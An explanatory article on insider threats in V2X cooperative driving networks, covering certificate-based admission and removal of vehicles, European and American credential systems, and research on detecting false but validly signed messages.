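# Insider threats in cooperative driving networks: why trusted participants differ from external attackers

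## What cooperative vehicles share, and who counts as an insider

Vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X) is the wireless exchange of messages between vehicles, roadside equipment, mobile networks and other road users such as cyclists. Its main purpose is safety. Drivers and their cars' cameras and radar can only react to what is in view, but a radio message can come from a car that has broken down beyond the next bend. In cooperative driving, vehicles use such messages to warn their drivers or adjust their own speed.

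The receiving vehicle acts on data from other senders, so a false message can make it brake unnecessarily or miss a real hazard. V2X systems therefore have senders sign their messages with cryptographic credentials that only registered devices hold. This keeps out unregistered senders but does not stop a registered device from sending false data. Security researchers call whoever controls such a device an insider. How serious the insider threat is, and how much it differs from forgery by an outsider, depends on what the messages contain and what a receiver can check about them.

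### Status messages and hazard warnings

A V2X car carries a radio called an on-board unit, and fixed radios called roadside units stand at junctions and beside motorways. The basic transmission is the status message, a signed broadcast of a vehicle's own position, speed and heading that every radio in range can pick up. American engineers call it a Basic Safety Message, and Europeans call it a Cooperative Awareness Message.

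*Cooperative Awareness Messages*, a study of cars on the European market in real traffic and while parking, found that the cars sent status messages more than twice a second on average. Volkswagen says in *A milestone for greater road safety* that its V2X system, Car2X, has a range of up to 800 metres. A car travelling at 100 km/h takes about 29 seconds to cover that distance, so with good reception it could learn of a stationary vehicle well before reaching it.

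Cars and roadside units also send warnings about events, such as emergency braking, the tail of a traffic jam, a wrong-way driver or an animal on the road. Traffic lights can broadcast their current colour and the time of the next change. A status message describes its own sender, so a receiver can in principle check it against the vehicle its cameras see. Seeing the sender does not verify a warning about an animal, which may be far away from that vehicle.

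In most cases, the receiving car shows a warning on the dashboard for its driver to judge. Volkswagen's optional Travel Assist can also slow the car, within limits, before the end of a queue comes into view, without a human judging the warning first. The industry is moving towards such automatic responses. 5GAA, an association of carmakers, telecoms companies and technology firms, describes plans for the crash-test programmes that rate new cars in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). China's programme for 2027 is exploring warnings triggered by V2X, and Europe's roadmap for 2029 considers V2X in tests of systems that intervene in the driving.

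### Cooperative perception and the three kinds of fusion

Status messages cover only vehicles with radios, which leaves out pedestrians and many older cars. Cooperative perception helps fill this gap by having vehicles share what their sensors detect, so that each has data on objects hidden from its own sensors. Most of the research concerns LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of three-dimensional points. LiDAR cannot detect objects behind a parked lorry, and it records few points on distant ones.

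Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, write the process as a single formula. Simplified a little, it reads:

y = g( f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ) )

Here V is the receiving vehicle's own sensor data, and A and the Xs are data from other vehicles. Each vehicle applies f to its data before sharing, the receiver applies g afterwards, and y is the resulting list of detected objects. The three kinds of fusion differ in how they divide the processing between f and g.

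In early fusion, f does almost no processing. Vehicles send raw point clouds, and the receiver merges them and runs its detector on the result. In late fusion, f is the entire detector. Each vehicle detects the objects around it and sends a short list of bounding boxes, which give each object's position and size. Intermediate fusion splits the neural network between sender and receiver. Each vehicle runs the first layers and sends the output, a grid of numbers called a feature map, and the receiver's network completes the detection.

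Suppose a LiDAR sweep holds 100,000 points, each stored as four numbers of four bytes, and the sensor completes ten sweeps a second. Sharing the raw points takes 128 megabits per second before compression. A bounding box needs about seven numbers, so sending thirty boxes ten times a second takes about 0.07 megabits per second, nearly two thousand times less. Vehicles that send even these short lists too often can saturate the radio channel, according to *Analysis of Message Generation Rules for Collective Perception*.

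Sharing only a short list of detected objects, as in late fusion, makes perception less accurate. A detector that sees three points on a cyclist may report nothing, whereas those three points combined with five from another car might have been enough. Zhang and colleagues describe early and intermediate fusion as significantly more accurate than late fusion, and intermediate fusion as a good compromise between accuracy and network load. Inventing a car is also easier under late fusion, where an attacker only has to add one box to a list, than under the other two schemes, where it has to fabricate a convincing point cloud or feature map. But each participant has the shared perception model on its own computer, so Zhang and colleagues assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model down to its parameters.

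### What a receiver can verify

The direct radio link between vehicles provides neither authentication nor encryption, and it needs no SIM card or connection to a phone network, according to Rochester Institute of Technology's teaching slides *Introduction to Connected Vehicle Security* (2026). Anyone with a suitable radio can transmit. A higher layer adds security, which the IEEE 1609.2 standard defines in the United States and a closely related standard defines in Europe.

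That layer uses digital signatures. The sender signs each message with its private key and sends a certificate, in which a credential authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to an accepted device. The receiver uses the public key to check the signature, then checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on its trust list, that both certificate and message are current, and that no one has revoked the certificate. If every check succeeds, the receiver has established that the message came from the holder of an accepted key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

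A signed message may still contain false data. Zhang and colleagues explain that the protection starts only when a vehicle puts its data in a signed message, so an attacker who controls the vehicle can change the data beforehand, and the false data gets a genuine signature. Researchers call this data fabrication.

To protect drivers' privacy, cars sign messages with pseudonym certificates, which prove membership without revealing which vehicle holds them. Cars switch to a new certificate about every five minutes, because otherwise anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow a driver around town. According to the Rochester slides, each vehicle uses roughly 1,040 certificates per year. Only designated authorities can link them to a particular car, so a receiver learns little more than that an accepted device sent the message. If a vehicle holds several valid certificates at once, whoever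 controls it can pose as several vehicles, which is known as a Sybil attack.

### Insiders and outsiders

*Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2018) gives a widely applicable definition of the insider and describes any attacker along five dimensions. The last column below applies this scheme to a registered car whose controller sends a false safety message.

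| Dimension | Possible values | False safety message |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Insider: an authenticated member of one or more vehicle networks. Outsider: not authenticated, with restricted access | Insider |
| Motivation | Malicious: wants to do harm, without personal gain. Rational: wants profit, and is more predictable for it | Malicious |
| Scope | Local: controls a few entities in a small area, such as one junction. Extended: controls several across a wide area | Local |
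| Method | Active: has to do something. Passive: only listens or observes | Active |
| Goal | Direct: reaches the target itself. Indirect: reaches it through other targets | Direct |

Of the five, only membership depends on credentials. Someone who defaces a road sign to fool cameras is an outsider with an indirect goal. Someone who uses a registered vehicle to spread false accusations about an honest vehicle until others exclude it also has an indirect goal, but is an insider.

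The 2018 definition includes the wiring inside the car in its "vehicle networks", so a mechanic with a laptop plugged into the dashboard is an insider to that car even without being able to send V2X messages. For cooperative driving, an insider is better defined more narrowly as an attacker who controls a participant with valid V2X credentials. Any other attacker is an outsider, who can still jam the channel, replay old messages, forge signals to a car's sensors or alter the physical scene.

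The distinction also assumes that nobody can forge a signature, an assumption that Monteuuis and colleagues state explicitly. According to the Rochester slides, a quantum computer could break the signature algorithm now in use. An outsider who did that could sign as any vehicle on the road.

### The kinds of insider

In most research papers, the insider is an owner who tampers with the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with physical control of at least one participating car, who can manipulate its sensors, change its software and send arbitrary data. A dishonest mechanic briefly has similar access. Monteuuis and colleagues describe one who installs modified firmware that keeps injecting false data long after the car has left the garage.

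An attacker can compromise a car remotely without the owner's involvement or knowledge. The 2018 model includes an attacker who sends malicious software updates over the air. Such an update could corrupt every car that installs it, whereas a tampering owner corrupts only one, so the attacker's scope becomes extended rather than local.

Someone can also copy the keys out of the car and transmit from a laptop at the roadside, with no vehicle or sensors, and without being where the messages place the sender. Monteuuis and colleagues note that European policy lets a vehicle hold several valid pseudonym certificates at once, and each can support its own ghost vehicle. The stolen certificates eventually expire, though, so the thief needs new ones to continue.

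A roadside unit stays in one place, but every equipped vehicle that passes receives its messages. The example in the 2018 model is a traffic light that broadcasts one colour and shows another. If a lorry blocks the camera's view of the lamp, the broadcast is the car's only information about the light's colour.

The controller of a faulty but honest vehicle has no malicious or rational motive, so the vehicle fits badly into the five dimensions, yet its messages can be as wrong and as well signed as an attacker's. Ordinary conditions can cause such faults. In *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) notes that safety-critical uses need positions accurate to within 1.5 metres, and that tall buildings degrade satellite positioning. A car in a city centre can therefore report itself in the wrong lane without anyone intending harm, and a receiver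 has no direct way to tell the error from a lie.

Staff of a credential authority can be insiders without a vehicle. They influence who counts as a participant, and a corrupt employee might undermine this membership test by issuing certificates to unvetted devices or revoking those of legitimate cars. Monteuuis and colleagues treat the authority as part of the defence, since it collects reports of misbehaviour and decides whom to exclude.

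### One false report, sent twice

*45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), by Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, illustrates the value of V2X with a car that breaks down just after a sharp bend. Suppose instead that no car has broken down, and an attacker parked nearby transmits a false report of a stationary vehicle in the lane beyond the bend while a real car approaches at 80 km/h.

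An outside attacker can send a false warning to an approaching car, since the radio link excludes no one. The car's security software discards any message without a signature. The attacker could create a certificate, but it would not lead back to any authority on the trust list. Copying a genuine certificate is easy, because cars broadcast theirs unencrypted, but the attacker cannot produce a signature that fits it without the matching private key. Altering someone else's message breaks its signature too. The best remaining attempt is to record a real breakdown warning and replay it the next day. Its signature and certificate may still be valid, but the message fails the time check. The driver sees no warning in any of these cases.

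If the attacker is instead an insider with the same radio in the same spot, the attacker can sign the same report with a current pseudonym certificate. The signature matches, the certificate leads to a trusted authority, the message is fresh, and no one has revoked the certificate. The only remaining check is of the content, if the receiving car performs one. The Rochester slides give the example of a vehicle that apparently travels 300 miles in ten seconds, but a stationary car on an ordinary road breaks no rule of that kind. The receiving car's cameras and LiDAR could contradict the report, but the bend blocks their view, and drivers need V2X most in places like this.

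So the car displays a warning on the dashboard, or its driver-assistance system reduces speed. The warning proves false a few seconds later, when the car rounds the bend and the road is empty. By then the car has already braked, and any vehicle behind it has had to react. Another vehicle beyond the bend could have shown sooner that the warning was false, but only if one was there and sharing its sensor data.

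### What is on the road in 2026

Most of Europe's cooperative vehicles are Volkswagens. Juan Alamo, a safety engineer at Toyota, told a congress in Istanbul in April 2026 that Europe had 2.5 million equipped vehicles on its roads and around 3,000 roadside units, Traffic Technology Today reported. CARIAD had said that 2.3 million Volkswagen vehicles had been produced with Car2X in Europe. This suggests a share of around nine in ten, although CARIAD's figure counts cars built and Alamo's counts cars on the road. If that share is right, how easy it is to become an insider in Europe depends largely on the security of one manufacturer's hardware and updates.

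The technology is standard in Volkswagen's ID.7, optional in the Golf, Tiguan, Passat and several other models, and available in some Cupra cars and commercial vans. Drivers have to switch it on, so fewer cars transmit than are equipped. Volkswagen reports that Germany's motorway operator has fitted more than 1,000 roadworks trailers with it and that Austria has roadside units throughout its motorway network.

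China has built more infrastructure. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) reports full coverage in 20 cities and over 11,000 roadside units, but fewer than 30 mass-production models with the technology and about 4% vehicle penetration in 2025. The firm forecasts about 25% penetration by 2030 if the government tightens its mandates. Chinese cars use a cellular radio standard, C-V2X, whereas Volkswagen uses an older one derived from Wi-Fi. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) reports that the cellular standard accounted for 82% of on-board units shipped in 2025 and attributes its growth to China overtaking Europe.

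The United States is phasing out its older Wi-Fi-based radios and has few equipped private cars. The congressional audit office, GAO (2022), found that some transport agencies had installed roadside equipment but few carmakers had built cars to use it. The federal government published a national deployment plan in August 2024, but 5GAA reports that the plan paused in 2025 with the change of administration. Under the new federal rules, the older radios must stop operating on December 14, 2026, according to 5GAA's *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025). Much of the American experience comes from pilots, such as Wyoming's, which equipped roughly 320 lorries, patrol vehicles and snowploughs for the state's stretch of Interstate 80, and one in Columbus, Ohio, which had 1,800 on-board units. An American insider today would more likely control a fleet vehicle or a roadside unit than a family car.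 In Asia, South Korea is testing 12 services on about 50 km of motorway between Daejeon and Sejong, Japan has allocated radio spectrum, and India's transport ministry has announced a mandate for vehicle-to-vehicle communication.

Nearly all of this concerns status messages and warnings. Cooperative perception is still experimental. Zhang and colleagues tested their attacks with three LiDAR-equipped vehicles at a test facility, and Ford and Baidu have collected research datasets on real roads. In 2025, 5GAA members demonstrated protection for pedestrians and cyclists in Paris traffic, using a newer 5G version of the direct radio link. The association's roadmap runs from driver warnings to cooperative driving and includes sharing detected objects and unprocessed sensor signals. Martina Ferrara Snider of ERTICO, a European association for intelligent transport, said at the Istanbul congress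 that current pilots were still fragmented and too small to show how such systems behave in real conditions.

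## The view that admission and removal keep insiders few

Engineers who design credential systems accept that an insider can send a false breakdown report that passes every signature check. ISO/TC 204, the international committee for transport system standards, acknowledges in *A Beginner's Guide to Intelligent Transportation System (ITS) Cybersecurity* that trusted devices can malfunction or behave maliciously. The designers argue that there need not be many such devices. The certificate check shuts out most would-be attackers, because getting past it requires control of a device that an authority has approved. Every false message then carries a certificate that the authorities can trace to that device, and they can expel it.

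*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) gives the most detailed account of such a system. A consortium of carmakers developed the design with USDOT, which had proposed in January 2017 to require V2X radios in new cars, so the system had to serve a whole national fleet. At full size it would issue about 300 billion certificates a year to 300 million vehicles. The largest certificate system at the time, used for chip payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion a year.

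### Admission, step by step

Admission starts with a certification service, which decides which device models may receive certificates and informs the body that sets up new devices. Guidance from ISO/TC 204 adds that each unit must show it is running approved, unmodified software. One way to check this is to compare a hash, a short fingerprint of the installed software that changes if anyone alters the code.

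Enrolment follows, in a secure environment and over a channel separate from the public network. The device first receives the certificates of the authorities it should trust, so it can check other senders' messages. The body setting up the device then attests to an enrolment authority that the device is eligible, and that authority issues an enrolment certificate. Brecht and colleagues compare this certificate to a passport. The device presents it to the credential system whenever it needs new pseudonym certificates.

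It was harder to decide how many pseudonym certificates to issue. In an earlier large trial, each certificate was valid for its own five-minute slot, so a car would need 105,120 a year. Cars connect to the credential system too rarely to fetch certificates as needed, so a car might have to store three years' supply, more than 300,000 certificates, and the secure storage would cost too much. Most would also go unused, since the average American commutes for less than an hour a day. Brecht and colleagues recommend giving each car at least 20 certificates per week, all valid for the whole week, and having the car switch between them.

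This choice lets whoever controls one car pose as twenty. Brecht and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off between wasted certificates and Sybil attacks. The registration authority, which handles cars' requests for certificates, limits the damage by refusing any device a second set for the same week. It also rejects requests from devices that the system has expelled.

According to ISO/TC 204, a certificate also lists the applications and roles open to the device, and receivers check each message against that list. An insider in a family car therefore cannot ask traffic lights for priority as an ambulance would. This check does not stop false breakdown reports, because any equipped car may report a breakdown.

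### Why no single authority can follow a car

Pseudonym certificates protect drivers only while nobody knows which ones belong to the same car, and the obvious concern is the credential system's own staff. Brecht and colleagues therefore divide the work among separate organisations, so that at least two would have to collude to learn anything useful for tracking.

| Organisation | What it handles | What it cannot see |
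|---|---|---|
| Location proxy | The car's network address | The content of the car's request, which is encrypted |
| Registration authority | The car's enrolment certificate and its request | The car's network address and the content of its pseudonym certificates |
| Pseudonym authority | Each pseudonym certificate, which it creates | Which car receives a certificate, and which certificates go to the same car |
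| Two linkage authorities | One component each of a number inside every certificate | The other's component |

The registration authority splits each car's request into requests for single certificates and mixes them with those of other cars. In the prototype it shuffled 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever came first, before passing them on.

The registration authority has to order thousands of certificates for a car without being able to recognise them later on the road. Brecht and colleagues solve this problem with a technique they call butterfly keys. The calculation uses G, a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a secret number is easy, but the design assumes that nobody can recover the number from the result.

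The car picks a secret number a and sends the registration authority the point A = aG, along with a function f that turns a counter i into a random-looking number. For each i, the registration authority computes A + f(i)G and passes it to the pseudonym authority. The pseudonym authority adds a random contribution of its own, cᵢG, and certifies the result:

public key = A + f(i)G + cᵢG

private key = a + f(i) + cᵢ

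The pseudonym authority encrypts the certificate and cᵢ so that only the car can read them. The registration authority delivers the package but never learns cᵢ, so it cannot recognise the finished key. With one short request, a car can obtain years' worth of certificates.

The scheme also limits what insiders in the credential system itself can do. Only the car knows a, so no authority can sign messages in an existing car's name, even if several authorities pool their records. A corrupt employee could still help an unvetted device obtain certificates of its own.

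The linkage authorities make it possible to expel a car despite this secrecy. Their two components combine into a number that looks random in each certificate. If a misbehaviour authority, which collects reports from other cars, decides that a car is dishonest, the linkage, pseudonym and registration authorities can together help it block all of that car's later certificates in one step. An expelled device can return only after someone wipes it and enrols it again. Brecht and colleagues describe how to remove an insider once the authorities have found one, but leave the methods for detecting dishonest cars to other work.

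### The 2018 risk assessment

Brecht and colleagues summarise an unpublished risk assessment of how much harm the remaining insiders could do. The assessors considered applications that can notify drivers, for example of an imminent collision, but cannot control the car on the basis of a radio message alone.

They also assumed that devices store and use their private keys in secure hardware. Under this assumption, a thief cannot copy keys to a laptop, so every insider needs a physical, approved device. Brecht and colleagues take this protection as given, since their paper does not cover the security of on-board computers or of the credential system's own components.

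They also assume that present cryptography is acceptably secure for the credential system as a whole. The design allows for replacement algorithms that withstand quantum computers, but butterfly keys would need a redesign because they depend on the same elliptic-curve mathematics as today's signatures.

On this basis, the assessors found no direct risk to life from hacking the credential system. An intruder could use it to send false messages or to stop honest ones, for example by revoking large numbers of legitimate cars. Stopping honest messages would leave drivers without warnings, as they were before V2X, while false messages would give them unnecessary warnings but leave them in control. Neither attack would make collisions more likely than if the system did not exist.

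The conclusion depends heavily on that last comparison. Suppose that V2X prevents a thousand deaths a year and an attack disables it for a year. A thousand more people die than if the system had been working, but no more than if it had not existed, so by the assessors' measure the attack poses no direct risk to life. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks would clearly reduce the system's safety benefits. The conclusion also assumes that drivers react calmly to false warnings, since a driver who brakes hard for a hazard that isn't there could cause a collision.

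The assessors thought the main danger was that drivers who receive too many false warnings might switch the system off. V2X works only if most vehicles take part. A warning about another car requires both cars to have working systems, so each driver who switches off also removes a source of warnings for everyone else. If 90% of cars have their systems on, both cars will have them on in about 81% of chance encounters. At 70%, the figure falls to 49%.

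The designers want to keep insiders few because, on this finding, one false warning does little harm but many ruin the system. If one car in 100,000 sends false warnings and a driver passes 1,000 equipped cars a day, the driver meets a dishonest car about once every hundred days, or less often if the authorities keep expelling such cars. Most drivers would probably put up with that. The estimate is less reassuring if the dishonest cars are unevenly spread, because an insider who parks beside a busy motorway can reach thousands of drivers in a day.

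It also applies only to warnings. Systems that slow the car themselves, such as Volkswagen's Travel Assist, are outside what the assessors considered.

### The European trust model

Europe relies on a written certificate policy for all participants. The 2019 version, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2019), sets out a chain of trust headed by a policy authority of representatives from member states, carmakers and other stakeholders. This authority approves root certificate authorities based on audits and appoints a trust list manager, who signs the European trust list. Governments and private companies can both run root authorities, and an EU root authority serves participants that do not want their own.

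In the American design, organisations called electors vote on which roots to trust, so there is no single signer at the top. Cars accept a root that a quorum of electors has endorsed. With five electors and a quorum of three, the system keeps working if an attacker compromises two of them.

Before admitting a device, a European enrolment authority checks the company that makes or operates it. The authority confirms through an independent database or official documents that the company exists, and by post or a similar procedure that the company authorised the application. It also checks that the product, down to brand, model and version, meets the compliance criteria. The company then registers each unit with an identifier, a public key and a set of permissions, and the unit signs its first request with the matching private key. The authority vets the company and the model but relies on the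 company's records for each car. Only member states can grant the special permissions that police cars and similar vehicles need.

An authorisation authority issues the pseudonym certificates, which European documents call authorisation tickets. It sends the signature on each request to the enrolment authority, which confirms that the car is in good standing, so the car can stay anonymous to the authorisation authority. The American design divides this work among a larger group of authorities. Removal is also simpler in Europe, where pseudonym certificates are not revoked. An expelled car loses its enrolment, but its messages are still accepted until its existing certificates expire.

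The policy also does not authorise certificates for uses that could lead directly to death or personal injury, such as in nuclear plants, aircraft navigation and weapons. It does not list cars that brake automatically, but its wording suits a system that warns drivers better than one that acts for them.

### How far the two systems are in operation

The United States has companies that issue V2X certificates but no agreed national rules for them. Kolleda, Poling and colleagues (2018) told USDOT in *National Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Deployment Support* that the SCMS needed a governing manager. They warned that without an ownership and governance model, security levels could vary and devices that do not meet standard requirements could enrol. They also noted signs that the proposed mandate for V2X in new cars might not proceed.

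Seven years later, neither the United States nor Canada had a commonly accepted certificate policy, according to 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025). Providers such as BlackBerry Certicom had written their own, the company SCMS Manager had published a partial draft, and a Canadian government project had produced a model that never became law.

In an example from 5GAA, two devices with certificates from different providers reject each other's messages, even when both are honest, because neither provider's root trusts the other's. The lack of a common policy also weakens the argument that admission keeps insiders few, since independent auditors have no shared standard for checking who gets in. 5GAA warns that bad actors could exploit the resulting weaknesses. Its own draft policy, adapted from the European one, proposes audits and a trust list that three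 of five electors must sign.

Europe is still putting the common policy into use, though its third release dates from May 2024. The trust list has a level for testing (Level 0), an intermediate level (Level 1) and a level for full operation (Level 2). In 2020 the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an industry group, said that joining Level 0 required no audit. Microsec, a Hungarian certificate provider, reported in 2024 that only the Level 0 list was working. The transition to full requirements was to run until the end of 2025, after which Level 1 devices that did not fully comply could stay at that level as legacy units.

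Progress since then has been uneven. INTEGRITY Security Services (2025), an American certificate provider, announced in September 2025 that it had joined the European list at Levels 1 and 2. ERTICO reports that on-board units from the traffic technology company Yunex were the first in Europe to pass evaluation at Level 1, two years after the company's roadside units did. The requirements for cars were still being revised in January 2026, the date of the latest version of the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Protection Profile Vehicle C-ITS station* (2026), a specification for certifying the security of vehicle units.

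Wille, Skytterholm and Meland (2025), in *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, found that operational credential systems remained limited among European road authorities, with Austria and Germany ahead of other countries. They attribute this partly to a shortage of specialists in the transport sector, which will lead many authorities to outsource the work. The European Commission still describes the website that publishes the trust list as a pilot.

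Many of Europe's V2X-equipped cars were on the road before the shared system was ready for them. Microsec counted more than 1.5 million Volkswagens with V2X in 2024, when the trust list worked only for testing. Those cars depended on Volkswagen's own credential system. The trust list can now connect that system with the EU root, as in an Austrian project that Herbert Füreder of Yunex presents in *European C-ITS-PKI Theory and Application* (2025). Auditors have also assessed Volkswagen's system under the European policy. TÜV NORD's *Customer list Trust Service Provider according to C-ITS Certificate Policy* gives 27 February 2026 as the expiry date of the resulting certificates. The list includes only certificates that customers agree to publish, so it does not show whether Volkswagen has renewed them.

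## The view that a valid signature does not make a message true

Brecht and colleagues leave open how the authorities would find a dishonest car. Researchers who work on misbehaviour detection, which means checking the content of authenticated messages, doubt that the credential system can identify one. A certificate records an authority's judgement of a device, but a breakdown warning makes a claim about a stretch of road a few seconds ago, which the authority knows nothing about.

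5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) points out that stolen keys, altered software and faulty sensors can all put false data under a valid signature. Stricter admission makes theft and tampering rarer but is much less effective against faults, which can develop after enrolment. A driver approaching a reported hazard also cannot wait for an authority to investigate the sender. On this view, the receiving car has to judge each message itself within a second or two, even when the sender's certificate is valid.

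### From trusting senders to judging data

The argument dates back to at least 2004, when Golle, Greene and Staddon proposed that each car hold a model of what can happen in a vehicle network. One rule might be that two cars within radio range of each other must have detected each other. If incoming data conflicts with the model, the car looks for explanations in which some senders are malicious. It scores these explanations, favouring those with few malicious senders, and accepts the data that fits the best one.

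Suppose car A reports a car E just ahead of it, while B, C and D, all close enough to notice E, report nothing there. The receiver assumes that the smaller group is lying, so it ignores E. Now suppose A also signs messages as three invented cars that confirm E. Four identities now report E and three report nothing there, so by the same rule the receiver concludes that B, C and D are lying. The method therefore needs a second assumption, which Golle and colleagues state, that cars can tell at least some other cars apart. Brecht and colleagues later recommended giving each car twenty simultaneously valid certificates, which makes this assumption harder to satisfy.

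Raya and Hubaux (2007), in *Securing vehicular ad hoc networks*, designed a security architecture around digital signatures but also required a check on message content, because "the sender can be legitimate while the message contains false data". They expected misbehaviour because the network would have very many independent owners, some with obvious motives. A driver might invent a traffic jam to clear the road ahead, or misreport speed after an accident to escape liability.

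They also describe an attack they call the bush telegraph, in which an attacker controls several cars along a chain that passes on a warning. Each car adds an error small enough for its neighbours to tolerate. If receivers accept a discrepancy of 20 metres, five such cars can shift the reported position of a hazard by 100 metres without any message looking wrong.

The next step was to assign trust to the data itself. In 2008 Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues, in *On Data-Centric Trust Establishment in Ephemeral Ad Hoc Networks*, argued that cars meet too briefly to build reputations, and that drivers care whether there is ice on the road, whoever reports it. In their scheme each report gets a weight between 0 and 1. The weight still depends partly on authentication, along with the type of sender (a police car starts higher than a private one), its distance from the event, the age of the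 report and whether the authorities have revoked the sender. The receiver then combines all the reports about an event.

The conclusion depends on how the receiver combines the reports. Suppose two cars near a supposed accident report it, each with weight 0.9, and three cars farther away report a clear road, each with weight 0.5. A majority vote gives a clear road, three to two. A weighted vote gives an accident, 1.8 to 1.5. Bayesian inference treats each weight as the probability that the report is right, so the two reports with weight 0.9 favour an accident by 0.9² to 0.1², or 81 to 1, and the other three carry no information. With no prior opinion, the receiver would put the probability of an accident at about 99%. With a prior of one in a thousand, which Raya and colleagues used as a conservative figure, the result is 7.5%, and two more accident reports with weight 0.9 raise it to 87%.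 A low prior protects the car against invented accidents but also makes it slower to accept real ones.

In the simulations, no method performed best in every case. Bayesian inference resisted false reports best when correct reports carried more weight than false ones. Weighted voting did best when false reports carried more weight, which can happen when the attackers are closer to the event. When all weights were low, the best method was Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets a report count as partly uncertain instead of treating doubt as evidence against the event.

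All of this assumes that there are several witnesses and that most of them are honest. In the simulated motorway traffic, a car received reports from an average of 17 others before it reached an icy patch. If only 4% of those cars had radios, as in China in 2025, it would have received reports from fewer than one car on average. The driver approaching the false breakdown beyond the bend has only one report and no others to compare it with.

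In a 2018 survey of the field in *IEEE Communications Surveys & Tutorials*, van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues separate node-centric methods, which judge a sender by its behaviour or reputation, from data-centric ones, which judge the message. They divide the data-centric methods into plausibility checks, which test a message against a model of the physical world, and consistency checks, which test it against other messages.

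### Four checks on a status message

Status messages suit this kind of checking because the sender describes its own motion several times a second, and motion obeys simple laws.

A plausibility check tests whether a car could have moved as far as its messages claim. *VASP*, a 2023 collection of simulated attacks by Ansari, Petit and colleagues from the chipmaker Qualcomm, uses 455.3 km/h as the highest top speed of any road car. At that speed a car covers 12.6 metres in 100 milliseconds, the shortest normal gap between messages. A sender whose position jumps by 30 metres in that time would have to be travelling at 1,080 km/h, so the receiver can discard the message. Allowing for a satellite error of 1.5 metres in each position raises the limit to 15.6 metres. An ordinary car at 130 km/h moves only 3.6 metres between messages, so it could overstate its movement by about 12 metres and still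 pass. Other rules of this type reject a message whose stated position lies beyond radio range, or a sender that transmits more than ten times a second.

Checking messages for consistency over time limits what an attacker can claim. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second announces emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared. One second later it should report a speed of 22 metres per second and a position 26 metres farther on. If the position has moved 30 metres, the car has not braked. One of the VASP attacks fails this check because an invented "ghost" vehicle signals hard braking and then drives on. A more careful attacker calculates the expected speed and position, reports those, and passes.

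A receiver can also check whether a message agrees with those from neighbouring cars. If two cars, each 4.5 metres long, report positions one metre apart in the same lane, at least one report is wrong. Ansari and colleagues describe an attacker who causes this conflict on purpose, shifting its reported position onto the victim's so that the victim's automated driving system may register a collision. A third car that receives both messages can detect the conflict, but needs more evidence to determine which message to drop.

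The fourth check compares messages with sensor readings. If a message places a stationary car 40 metres ahead and the receiver's radar finds nothing nearer than 90 metres, the message is probably false, and the attacker cannot hide the mismatch by making the numbers in the message consistent. This works only where the receiver's sensors can detect objects at the claimed position. A roadside unit with a camera can make the same comparison with a better view from above the traffic. If a car claims to be in the junction and the nearest vehicle on camera is seven metres from the claimed position, the unit raises an alarm.

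### How many attacks the checks catch

To measure a detector, researchers need to know which messages are false, so they use simulated traffic. VeReMi, a dataset that van der Heijden and colleagues released in 2018, contains five attacks, all on position. F2MD, a later simulation framework with its own detectors, has 20, and VASP has 68. Most of VASP's attacks fill one field, such as speed or heading, with constant, random, very high or very low values. Others target particular warnings.

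One of these attacks targets the warning about crossing traffic at junctions. A receiving car calculates when each approaching car will reach the junction and warns its driver if the times match. If one car is 100 metres from the junction at 25 metres per second and the receiver is 50 metres away at 12.5, both will arrive in four seconds, so the receiver should warn its driver. If the first car falsely reports 10 metres per second, the receiver calculates that it will arrive in ten seconds and gives no warning. Ansari and colleagues rate this attack as high risk because it could cause a fatal accident.

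In another high-risk attack, the attacker introduces a ghost car at the edge of radio range, moves it closer over many messages along a believable track, and makes it brake just in front of the target. The attacker can also mix occasional false messages with genuine ones, which makes detection harder.

Researchers usually report detection results as precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of false messages that raise an alarm, and F1 is an average of the two that is high only if both are. The VASP team considered an attack well detected if the best available detector scored at least 0.8 on all three. VeReMi's detectors met that standard for two of the 68 attacks, F2MD's for 11, and the team's own for 37.

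The gap flatters the newer detectors. The team took the older results from published papers, which covered far fewer attacks, so many of the older detectors' low ratings probably reflect attacks that nobody had tried on them. The total of 37 also hides large differences between the kinds of false data:

| False data | Attacks | Well detected by the team's detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle size | 18 | 15 |
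| Position | 7 | 5 |
| Junction warning | 6 | 5 |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car turns) | 6 | 3 |
| Acceleration | 6 | 2 |
| Speed | 6 | 1 |
| Heading | 7 | 1 |

The team rates false vehicle sizes as low risk, since other cars avoid an oddly large vehicle, and it names position, speed and acceleration as the riskiest fields. Its detectors did poorly on two of those three. The team got its strong result for junction warnings after chaining several detectors for the warnings it studied, which suggests that protection has to suit the application as well as the message.

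More recently, Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues (2026) tested the checks against an attacker who knows them. In *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm*, they simulated an attack called SixPack v2, in which the attacker reports emergency braking while driving on normally, then gradually returns its reported position to the real one. Each reported movement is physically believable. In 20 minutes of simulated Luxembourg traffic, 27 of 536 vehicles attacked this way.

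F2MD's check on message content did badly, even in the configuration that worked best against this attack. Its median precision was slightly above 0.4 when a tenth of the vehicles checked messages, but fell to about 0.23 when all of them did, so roughly three in four alarms were false. The researchers attribute the drop to more overlapping reports, which raised the number of false alarms.

They then compared the broadcast positions with what cameras at traffic lights would see within 100 metres, allowing a difference of two metres. This produced no false alarms. With cameras at all 43 traffic lights, the median F1 was 0.94, which at perfect precision means a recall of about 0.89.

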